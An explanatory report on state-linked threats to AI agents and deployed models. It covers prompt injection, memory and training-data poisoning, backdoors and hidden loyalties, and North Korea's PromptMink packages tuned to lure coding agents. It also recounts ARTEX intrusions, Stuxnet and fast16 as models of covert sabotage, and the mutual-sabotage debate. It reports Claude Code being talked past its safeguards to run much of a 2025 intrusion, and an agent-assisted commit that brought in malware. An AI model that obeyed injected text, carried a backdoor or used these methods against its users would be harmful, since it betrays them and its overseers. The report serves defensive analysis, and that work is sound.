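# State malware against AI agents and slow alteration of deployed models' behaviour

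## What an AI agent consists of and how its behaviour can be altered

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, files and often a memory, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Programmers use coding agents to write and test software, and government agencies are bringing AI into policy research, intelligence analysis and military operations. Anyone who takes control of an agent can use whatever it can reach, which may include private files, passwords and the code it writes for other people. This makes agents an obvious target for states. A state may also want to shift, over weeks or years, the answers that a popular model gives or the way an agent works inside another country's ministry.

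State malware against AI agents and slow alteration of deployed models' behaviour both attack the integrity of an AI system, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define as the system's freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. They cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. They consider states the most likely attackers because states have the motive, the money and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems.

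### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a login page that rejects valid passwords. Her request is a small part of what the model receives. A program on her computer puts it into a prompt, the whole text the model works on, along with other information such as details of her machine (InfoQ, 2026). The program then sends the prompt to the company that runs the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that follows in Codex, the company's coding agent. The model outputs a request to use a tool, perhaps to open a file. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model works on the longer prompt. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

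The model weights underlie all this. They are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has fixed and that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. They stay the same while the agent repairs the login page. To change them, an attacker needs some way into the training. Banerjee and Aarne think the main one is data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An outsider can publish such material on the open web, where developers gather text for the first and largest stage of training, but can't know whether it will get past their filters. The later stages draw mostly on private data, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an intruder could replace the finished weights with an altered copy. As a defence they suggest checksums, which are short codes computed from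 a file. If anyone alters the file, its checksum no longer matches the original.

The system prompt consists of the provider's general rules for the agent. In Codex, it comes first in the prompt, followed by descriptions of the available tools, instructions from the user's side, and the conversation so far (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*). According to ZenML, the provider's server fixes this order, so the programmer's computer supplies most of the layers but does not control the first.

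Her project probably also has an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads at the start of work and treats as standing instructions. The file might set a coding style and list the tests to run. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a guide on a personal website, there can be one such file for a whole machine and another for each project. A project's file is stored with its code, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's instructions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, notes in its documentation that the model takes these files as context and that nothing enforces them. To block an action reliably, the user needs a separate check that runs before the tool does. A line in the file that forbids sending out passwords is therefore weak protection against an instruction to send them elsewhere in the same file.

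An agent's long-term memory consists of records it writes in one session and reads in later ones. Claude Code, for example, starts each session afresh and then loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes, which Anthropic says hold build commands, debugging insights and preferences. If it noted last month that the login tests need a particular server, it can use that note today. But because the agent writes its notes from what it has seen, an outsider who controls some of what it sees can try to plant false facts or instructions in its memory. Researchers have tried this attack, called memory poisoning, in experiments.

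The agent then reads the project's files, error reports and perhaps a web page about login failures. All of this text enters the same prompt as the programmer's request. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if its user had written it. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, could expose an automated workflow's secret keys when it processed untrusted material from the site. The text of a malicious page also stays in the prompt after the agent first reads it. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that every later prompt in Codex includes the entire conversation history, including tool outputs.

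Tools let the agent run commands, edit files and call outside services. The agent chooses among them partly by their descriptions, which the tools' makers write. A dishonest maker can misdescribe a tool or have it return false results. To fix the login page, the agent may also install a package, which is ready-made software from a public library. Most packages have dependencies, other packages they need to run, and a fault in one of these spreads to every program that relies on it. A supply-chain attack corrupts software or data that victims obtain from someone else. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that a group it calls Stardust Chollima, which it links to North Korea, used stolen maintainer credentials in March 2026 to corrupt Axios, a package in the npm library. In June the same group added a malicious dependency to at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building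 AI software. PromptMink, another North Korean campaign, aimed its packages at coding agents in particular.

The last component is the connection to the provider. In Codex, a configuration file on the user's computer holds the address to which the program sends its prompts. An intruder who changed that address could route the whole conversation through their own server, read it, and rewrite the replies before the agent acts on them.

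| Part | Who can change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer's staff; indirectly, anyone whose text enters the training data | Until the next model, or longer if the same data trains that one too |
| System prompt | The provider, or an intruder on its servers | Until the provider corrects it |
| Instruction files | The user, the employer, contributors to the project, any program with access to the disk | Until someone cleans the file |
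| Long-term memory | The agent, and so indirectly the authors of what it reads | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Retrieved pages | Anyone who can publish where the agent looks | One session |
| Tools | The maker or operator of the tool | Until the maker repairs it or the user removes it |
| Packages | Their maintainers, and thieves who hold a maintainer's credentials | Until someone removes the package and whatever it installed |
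| Connection to the provider | The user, or any program that can edit the settings | Until someone restores the address |

A retrieved page normally affects only one session, but its influence can last longer if it reaches the agent's memory. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces how a malicious document can enter through a web search, redirect the agent's reasoning, persist in its memory and set off an unauthorised action in a later task. The text can then stay in memory for months, so a programmer who notices odd behaviour in March may have no reason to suspect a page the agent opened in January.

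### Two kinds of campaign

Malware aimed at agents is designed to take over an agent or act through it. It typically changes something on the victim's machine, such as an instruction file or a package, and it can succeed within minutes because the agent already has permission to read files and run commands.

Slow alteration changes behaviour through the material a model learns from or through what a deployed agent reads and remembers. One method, LLM grooming, is to publish material in bulk so that language models absorb or cite it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest another, though they report no instance of it. Attackers could coax a chatbot into giving the answers they want and then press "thumbs up", so that a developer who trains on user ratings reinforces those answers. Slow alteration is hard to see because behaviour also changes as developers update models and agents accumulate notes. Gradual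 change in behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it, is called drift. Noticing drift requires a baseline, a fixed record of earlier behaviour to compare with current behaviour.

Campaigns differ in aim as well as in speed. Sabotage makes a model less capable, and subversion makes it serve the attacker. An attacker who causes a coding model to blunder more often has sabotaged it; if he causes it to leave openings that he knows how to use, he has subverted it. Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to show up fairly readily in performance tests. Of the forms of subversion they rank political bias as the least worrying, because a model that leans one way all the time will do so under questioning as well. A backdoor in a model is harder to find. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, and the word, phrase or situation that switches it on is its trigger; an evaluator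 who never hits on the trigger sees an ordinary model. (In ordinary computer security, a backdoor means hidden access to a machine.)

The form they fear most is the secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance a particular party's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. In 2026 they judged that models still lacked the abilities this would require but might acquire them in the near future. Backdoors are already feasible, and researchers have planted them in test models.

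### When the agent is the weapon

According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX is a harness, software that wraps around a language model and gives it a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Its developer published the code openly and withdrew it in October 2026 because of misuse, but copies were already in circulation. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* describes the developer as a Chinese engineer who meant ARTEX to help organisations with their defences.

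Microsoft found that a group it tracks as Storm-0940 had used ARTEX since September against hundreds of organisations, including ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the group often gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, and that it tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts at 2,900 attempts a minute. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* adds that most of the targeting failed.

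CrowdStrike described a separate campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, starting on 17 October. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports about 140 compromised targets, but that figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intruders had succeeded.

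In these campaigns the agents did what their operators wanted. A person chose the targets and set the goals, the model (mostly the Chinese model DeepSeek, in Vapor Panda's case) generated the commands, and the victims need not have used any AI. Kaspersky, another security company, studied a smaller campaign that used a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The program planted on the victims' machines contained no AI and only executed the commands it received. Kaspersky concluded that such attacks pose no fundamentally new problem for detection, because the actions on the compromised machine are familiar and only the speed has changed.

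In an earlier, less clear-cut case, in September 2025, intruders used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, 2025). The intruders got round its safeguards by presenting the operation as legitimate security testing. They were therefore manipulating an agent they ran themselves, whereas an attack on an agent, in the sense that matters for PromptMink or memory poisoning, turns it against the person it works for. CrowdStrike (2026), in announcing its annual report, called AI a "tool, target, and force multiplier" for attackers, and news coverage easily conflates the first two.

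### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for claims about attacks on AI systems varies widely in strength and can be sorted into four grades. The strongest is a campaign that someone has observed and attributed to a state. Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an attack. It often comes from a company that publishes only part of the evidence it has seen. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government backed the 2025 campaign, but China denied this, and no independent agency had confirmed the claim when Fox Business reported it.

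The next grade covers observed campaigns that are criminal or unattributed. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* attributed an ARTEX operation against South Korean financial firms to an "unknown threat actor", and CrowdStrike later said it was probably the work of an individual based in China. The suspected ARTEX breaches at US agencies also belong in this grade for now. US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). But the FBI's public alert on ARTEX, issued on 13 November, did not mention those breaches or blame China for them, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

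Attacks shown only in a test rank below these. A test can prove that a method works on a given system, but not that anyone has used it. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and released code or data. Most of the 22 dealt with prompts, memory and tools in a single agent, and threats that persist or unfold over a long period received less attention. The sample is small, and the reviewers do not claim that it represents the whole field, but it suggests that slow alteration is among the less tested dangers.

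The weakest grade covers attacks that people have only argued are possible. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison an American coding model so that it leaves exploitable flaws in American software, and no one notices for nine months. Each step has some basis in research, but no one has reported an attack that combines them all.

Even in the top grade, "state-linked" can refer to military and intelligence units, contractors who work for them, or criminals whom a government tolerates. Security companies' labels, such as "China-nexus" and "China-aligned", seldom make clear which is meant. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft says China-based hackers exploiting critical SharePoint vulnerabilities to deploy Warlock ransomware* (2025) reports that in 2025 Microsoft saw two groups it considered Chinese state actors exploiting flaws in its SharePoint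 software, and a third, Storm-2603, using the same flaws to deploy ransomware. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the third group was based in China, but had found no links between it and other known Chinese groups and could not say with confidence what it was after. Kaspersky's evidence on the CyberStrikeAI campaign, which includes Chinese comments in the scripts and server restarts during Chinese business hours, points to a Chinese-speaking operator but does not show who employs that person.

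## Stuxnet and the reasons a state might sabotage another's AI

Stuxnet was malware that attacked centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and was discovered in 2010. SecurityWeek attributes it to the United States and Israel, as most sources do. Stuxnet involved no AI, but it is the best-documented case of a state making a rival's technology work badly instead of destroying it outright, and writers who expect states to sabotage AI projects use it as their model.

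### Two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast, fragile rotor. Iran's machine, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that Iran never got to run reliably. Langner (2013), who spent three years working on the Stuxnet code, writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran put up with constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed. It grouped them in cascades of 164. When vibration showed that one was in trouble, valves isolated it while the others kept running, and a grey dot appeared on the control-room screen. Press photographs from 2008 show President Ahmadinejad looking at screens with two such dots, which nobody at the plant would have found odd.

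The first version of Stuxnet attacked through those same valves. It took over the Siemens controllers that operated them and cut the plant's own control program off from the real valves and sensors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, the malware then closed the valves on 110 centrifuges in a cascade, left the other 54 open, and let the gas pressure rise. One of the conditions for stopping was a pressure five times the normal value. The operators saw nothing unusual. The malware had recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings and replayed them repeatedly, according to MacSurfer's summary of Langner's article in *Foreign Policy*.

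The attackers could have let the pressure climb until the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes Langner as saying they held back because Iranian engineers would have worked out the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers aimed to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during the attack.

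A later version changed the speed of the rotors instead of tampering with the valves. It drove them too fast and also took them through their critical speeds, at which a rotor resonates and shakes. Langner found this attack far simpler than the earlier one. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) notes how strange it is that the stealthier weapon came first and that the cruder one, which followed years later, was discovered fairly quickly. Langner dates the change to 2008 or 2009. He speculates that by then the attackers no longer cared much about discovery and were more interested in learning what this new kind of weapon could do.

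The campaign lasted at least about three years. In 2007 someone submitted a copy of the first version to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found the later version while investigating a customer's office computer in Iran that kept restarting. The broken centrifuges had not led anyone to the malware. Outside estimates commonly put the losses at around 1,000 centrifuges, but Langner considers the real outcome unclear. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the malware infected, and the problems that international inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had some other cause.

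That uncertainty is a large part of why Stuxnet is relevant to AI. The attackers chose a plant where machines already broke, and kept each intervention small enough for the damage to look like the usual breakdowns. AI training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, and agents make ordinary mistakes, so a few more of either might not stand out. Because of the replayed readings, an engineer who suspected a fault and checked the instruments would have found them normal. For an agent, the equivalent would be a log or test report that the intruder also controls. But the attackers needed very detailed knowledge of the plant, including the valve system Iran had improvised to cope with its bad centrifuges. Anyone who wanted to degrade a particular AI project by stealth would need to know it about as well.

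### fast16 and corrupted calculations

An older piece of malware, fast16, is in some ways a closer parallel because it attacked calculations. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, dates the malware's core components to 2005 in *fast16* (2026). One component, a driver running deep inside the operating system, inspected programs as the computer read them from disk. When it recognised certain engineering software, it altered the code in memory so that the software gave wrong answers. fast16 was built to spread across the network so that an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer on it would get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS notes that a check on a separate system would have exposed the error.

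*Fast16*, a follow-up by the security company Symantec, identified two of the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware tampered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material had passed a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding weapon. It then reduced the calculated pressure, slightly at first and more as the density rose. SentinelLABS had described small, systematic errors, but Symantec's analysis shows that they could become very large, with one routine reducing the result towards 1% of the true value.

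The engineers may have noticed the sabotage. Symantec says an expert could have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed only single values and left others that should have agreed with them. It also found that fast16 had separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that the code for one older version seemed to have been added after the code for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers saw strange results and went back to the older version, and the attackers then added code for it. Symantec offers this only as anecdotal evidence, and the effect on any weapons programme remains unknown.

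SentinelLABS does not say which state wrote fast16. It cites public reporting that connects LS-DYNA with Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons, and Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) finds it plausible that Iran was relying on such software at the time. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American and deployed against Iran. The name also appears in a list, leaked in 2017, of hacking tools that US National Security Agency operators might find on a target's computer. Operators who found fast16 were told that there was nothing to see and to carry on. This suggests that the agency knew of the tool, but not necessarily that the agency had made it.

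The first public account of fast16 appeared almost 21 years after the malware was written. For nearly a decade of that time, its main file was available on VirusTotal, where only one antivirus program classified it as malicious, with low confidence.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

Training a large model is also a long and expensive calculation whose result nobody knows in advance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will interfere with such calculations once the stakes are high enough. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

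They think the first state to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, could dominate every other state. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. The leading state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the result, and would endanger them along with everyone else if it lost control. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project, whatever the leader promises about peaceful use.

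The rival must also be able to reach the project, which the authors think is fairly easy. They think one undisclosed flaw in Slack or iPhone software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Staff whom a foreign service had recruited or extorted could then tamper with the weights or the training data, while hackers quietly disrupted training so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. The authors compare this to Stuxnet. Training runs are partly random and hard to predict even without sabotage, so a developer might blame a poor result on bad luck.

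They also argue that the leading state could not practically protect itself. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a corrupt employee could still sabotage it. If covert methods failed, the rival could escalate to overt cyberattacks on cooling or power, then to missiles. A state that foresaw this would not race for superintelligence.

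This combines a forecast about what states will do with a claim that the prospect of sabotage will keep the peace. The two fit together awkwardly, because a threat deters only those who know of it, whereas Stuxnet worked for as long as its victims were unaware of it. The authors answer that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, even where a single operation leaves few signs.

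It is also uncertain how well a training run's randomness would hide sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers regularly save copies of a model during training and record each copy's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If someone added random noise to the weights, the loss would jump and the record would show when. Bugs planted in the training software might be harder to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne exclude these from their analysis but call them quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

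### Visibility, escalation and dispersed computing

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in almost every respect. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress happens in small steps, with no obvious moment at which a rival must act. Even a rival that can watch the work may misjudge what the model can do.

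Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would be a clear enough line. David Abecassis, another critic, had objected that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They answer that, by most projections, it would take months to years. They add that a line need not be exact. No one knows precisely which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. But everyone would notice a blackout, so the example gives little evidence about whether vague lines would restrain sabotage meant to go unnoticed.

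*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that mutual sabotage would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. Staying within that narrow range would be hard, particularly because companies have their own good reasons to improve security.

On escalation, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of a nuclear response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that states have typically carried out sabotage in wartime. Stuxnet is an exception, but its target was a much weaker country without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond.

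Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They say an agreed ladder of responses would make an early step less likely to be mistaken for the start of a war. This is a fair defence of the proposal as policy, but it does less to support the forecast, because a leader who fears nuclear retaliation has a reason not to attack, no matter who caused the tension.

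Wildeford and Delaney think that developers may learn to spread their training across many sites, hide a data centre, or move a run elsewhere after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They say little about what happens if this changes. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defended the idea accepted that it might change, and suggested that states could agree to keep their computing concentrated so that they remain vulnerable to one another. A government that still believed it could win seems unlikely to agree to that.

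*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. But dispersing a project across sites would do less against poisoned data or a disloyal engineer, since all the sites would be working on the same model. For quiet methods like these, access to the training matters more than the location of the chips.

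Another objection is that the threat might not work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would press on regardless if it expected a firm response. Even if one did, they argue, the threat would still be useful, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its rivals would learn a good deal about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

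### Why a state might hold back

A state with the motive and access to sabotage a rival's AI model may still do better to steal it, since theft gives the state a model to use while sabotage only weakens the rival. Wildeford and Delaney believe that China could very likely steal an American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. The reader who defended the MAIM idea suggested counting theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. That definition makes the theory easier to satisfy, but the theory then predicts a good deal of ordinary spying and perhaps little degradation of anyone's models.

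Sabotage is also riskier than spying because it requires changing something rather than just copying files, and an investigator might find the change. If the victim then closes the way in, the saboteur's intelligence service can no longer spy by that route either. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to waste them on lesser targets, and that a state caught attacking American companies faces diplomatic consequences and risks retaliation. Stuxnet's discovery also let anyone study its code, and Langner took it for granted that other countries' hackers would copy its techniques.

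The attackers may also depend on the models they would be damaging. The intruders who used Claude Code, an American product, in September 2025 were believed by Anthropic to be working for the Chinese government. A campaign that made Claude worse at programming would have hindered them too. Poisoned text on the open web could also harm models built in the attacker's own country, since developers there may collect it for training. A backdoor largely avoids these problems because it affects the model only when a trigger is present, and the attacker knows the trigger and can avoid using it.

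The argument against sabotage is therefore weaker when applied to subversion. An agent that leaks a ministry's documents, or leaves openings in the code it writes, gives a spy what he wants, and he needs the agent to keep working well. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of North Korea, which would have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in the US government's agents if it learned that officials relied on them. States can have such motives without believing in superintelligence, and some motives are simpler. Theft for revenue seems to be behind PromptMink, the North Korean campaign against coding agents.

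Banerjee and Aarne judged sabotage itself unlikely at the level of AI they were describing, because the United States and China were not urgently racing to build AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development. They thought it plausible that AI would become instrumental to weapons development in the near future.

In late 2026 the second reason looks weaker than the first. Military interest in AI was growing fast by 2023, with the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rising from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August. But contracts for logistics or analysis do not make AI essential to a weapon. This autumn's ARTEX campaigns are better evidence, because groups linked to China used language models to do much of the work of breaking into other countries' networks. To the extent that such hacking serves a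 state, the model has become part of that state's offensive equipment, and a rival would have some reason to want it to perform badly. Public evidence is much less clear on whether AI has become as important to the design of missiles or warheads.

Whether there is an urgent race depends largely on what governments believe. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on the lead that a company might gain once AI does its own research, and they say that most frontier companies are planning for this. That is good evidence of a race among companies. But the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on Beijing or Washington regarding the other's next model as an emergency that would justify the risks of sabotage, and this evidence does not show that. No state is publicly documented to have degraded a rival's model during training, but fast16 went unreported for two decades,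 so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no one has tried.

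## PromptMink, a North Korean campaign aimed at coding agents

Evidence of a state stealing through coding agents is better than evidence of one sabotaging a rival's model. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) describes a campaign that he calls PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. Pezo, who works for ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for malware, followed the campaign for seven months from September 2025 and counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions. The packages stole passwords and keys from people who build cryptocurrency software, and in at least one case a coding agent helped bring the malware in. The Hacker News also links Famous Chollima to Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign that infects programmers through fake job offers, and to a scam involving fraudulent IT workers.

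### Bait packages and replaceable malware

The attackers used two kinds of package, bait and malware. A bait package did something useful with cryptocurrencies and contained no malicious code. Most of its many dependencies were famous packages with millions of downloads, but one or two were malware that the attackers had written to steal data. Installing the bait automatically installed the malware too, and people who read only the bait's own code had no way to see the theft.

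The earliest package Pezo found was one of the malicious ones, @hash-validator/v2, from September 2025. A bait package named for the Solana blockchain, @solana-launchpad/sdk, soon followed. Its first two versions were clean, and the third added @hash-validator/v2 as a dependency. Starting clean gives a package time to gain users. In graphalgo, another campaign that researchers link to North Korea, one package had more than 10,000 downloads before its makers added malware, according to The Hacker News' *Lazarus Campaign Plants Malicious Packages in npm and PyPI Ecosystems* (2026).

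ReversingLabs began to flag @hash-validator/v2 as malicious on 25 September, and npm removed it on 7 October. The attackers released a replacement, @validate-sdk/v2, the same day, with the same code and version number. They then updated the bait to point to the new package. The removal had not affected the bait, so it kept its name and whatever reputation it had built up.

The attackers did much the same in November. In *New Crypto Stealer on npm. A Two-Part Attack*, Polkovnychenko (2025), a researcher at the security company JFrog, described a bait package, which checked Ethereum addresses, and the malicious package it depended on. npm had removed the malicious package a couple of days earlier. On the day the article appeared, the attackers released a new version of the bait that used @validate-sdk/v2 instead. Polkovnychenko notes that the pair had gone undetected for over two weeks, and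 thinks this may be because people examine the package they are installing but not its dependencies.

The malware in @validate-sdk/v2 started as a 5.1-kilobyte program that searched the folder it was running in for the types of file where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and sent them to the attackers' server. Scanners kept catching it, so in February 2026 the attackers packed it into an executable with a complete copy of Node, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Any computer that installed the package for ordinary use could already run JavaScript, so Pezo concludes that the only purpose was to avoid detection. But the package was now about 85 megabytes, a suspicious size in itself. In March the attackers switched to compiled code written in the Rust language.

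The attackers also expanded what the malware could do over time. In late February they published a version on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and around then they began adding their own SSH key to victims' machines. SSH is a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and a machine lets in anyone whose key is on its list. The key gave the attackers a backdoor that would still work if a victim discovered the theft and changed every password. The Rust versions could also copy entire projects, including the source code.

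### Why documentation can win an agent's choice

A coding agent choosing a package relies more on text than a programmer does, who may ask colleagues what they use or stick to a package she has used before. Suppose a user asks for a bot that can launch a new cryptocurrency. The agent searches for packages and reads their READMEs, which the publishers write themselves. If one README describes exactly the function the agent needs, with examples close to the task, the agent has good reason to prefer that package to one with a terse README by an honest maintainer, and it may have little other information to judge by.

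This differs from prompt injection because the README need not contain any instruction to the agent. The agent does what its user wants but uses a malicious package, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none. Pezo compares the technique to the social engineering of programmers, but with an important difference: the attacker can test the lure first. He can give a publicly available model some typical tasks and see how often it picks his package. If the rate is low, he can change the README and try again without outsiders learning of the failures, whereas a scammer who practises on people risks a complaint each time. Pezo says attackers can do this, but reports no direct evidence that Famous Chollima did.

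It is also uncertain how far the group had agents in mind. Pezo argues that the real targets "might have been the AI coding agents" because the attackers published many packages, each with a README in which they boasted of how well it worked. Elsewhere he says more firmly that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but he gives no figures for either.

The READMEs are weak evidence of intent because the attackers evidently used a language model to write them. One still contained the model's question about whether it should "also obfuscate the README a bit". Models tend to write long, confident documentation for any reader, so the boasting may be a by-product of using one. Not every bait package had a boastful README, and Polkovnychenko describes the Ethereum package's as minimal.

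The attackers were certainly looking for human victims as well, so agents were probably one of several intended audiences. In *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, Rizzo, who works for the security company Panther, found PromptMink in more than 45 projects on GitHub, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading bots. A verified account on X promoted one source of these projects, and someone posted a link to another in a Reddit discussion about earning $100,000 a month. Rizzo could not tell whether the people promoting them were North Korean operatives or had been deceived themselves. The projects' descriptions were full of popular search terms, which would help a person using a search engine find them just as much as they would help an agent.

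### The Moltbook bot and the commit of 28 February

Pezo found two cases in which an agent appears to have adopted a bait package. The earlier one, from January 2026, was on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post about their work. A bot named Zora announced that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend. When asked about the hardest part, it said that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed.

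That fits Pezo's suggestion about how the lure works. But a model's account of why it did something can be wrong, and Zora's human owner, who also discussed the episode on X, may have influenced the choice. Pezo does not say whether the attackers got anything from Zora's machine.

The other case is the package openpaw-graveyard, an AI agent that Purple Squirrel Media seems to have built for a programming competition. According to The Hacker News, it creates an identity for itself on the Solana blockchain, trades cryptocurrency and talks to other agents on Moltbook. On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to the code) added @solana-launchpad/sdk to the package. The commit lists Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as co-author.

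Pezo's detailed account shows that the commit added the bait, which in turn brought in the malware, @validate-sdk/v2, though his introduction gives the impression that Claude added the malware directly. A coding agent helped write the change, and the trading agent then ran the malware where it could reach a cryptocurrency wallet.

The commit proves that a bait package got into a real project through a change Claude helped make, and that no check prevented it. It does not show who chose the package. The developer may have come across it on X and told Claude to use it, or Claude may have found it in a search and recommended it. A transcript of the session could settle this by showing what the developer asked for and what Claude had read before the package first came up, but Pezo does not cite one. Even if Claude chose it, the package's README may not have been the reason, because a name like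 "solana-launchpad" would suit the task by itself. Pezo says the malware gave the attackers access to the user's wallet and funds, but he does not report that they took any money.

Two cases are also weak evidence of how often agents install such packages compared with people. Both were discovered because the projects were public. One bot talked about its work on a forum, and the other project had its code on GitHub. A programmer who installs the same package on a private project leaves no trace for researchers to find. Rizzo gives weekly downloads for a few PromptMink packages, including 302 for one and 82 for another, but these figures do not separate agents from people, or victims from security companies' scanners.

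### The case for Famous Chollima

Most of the clues that Pezo lists would fit other attackers too. The early malware sent stolen data to a server on Vercel, a web hosting service that Famous Chollima has used repeatedly but that anyone can use. Cryptocurrency developers are natural targets for ordinary thieves as well as for a government that raises money through theft. Spending six months on a single package suggests an organised group, but not a specific one. Pezo also cites the paths on the attackers' servers to which the malware sent its data. Rizzo found similar paths in packages from many different npm accounts, which is good evidence that the packages belong together. The paths would point to Famous Chollima only if the group had used them in an earlier campaign, and Pezo gives no example of this.

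Connections to other campaigns are stronger evidence. Pezo found a lot of overlap with Contagious Trader, which hides malware in cryptocurrency trading bots, and saw that PromptMink's makers shared the group's habit of accidentally publishing readable copies of their code. Rizzo attributes the whole network to Famous Chollima with high confidence. Probably the best single piece of evidence is her finding that some PromptMink packages used servers that other researchers had already tied to North Korea. A commit in one of the projects also carried a time zone nine hours ahead of Greenwich. That fits both the Korean peninsula and Japan, and a programmer can set a computer's clock to any zone.

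These connections depend on earlier attributions. To link that campaign to Famous Chollima, OffSeq's *Contagious Trader campaign* cites the use of GitHub, npm and Vercel, encoded web addresses, and VPNs to hide where packages came from, but many criminals do all of these things. If researchers were wrong about Contagious Trader, they could easily be wrong about PromptMink for the same reasons.

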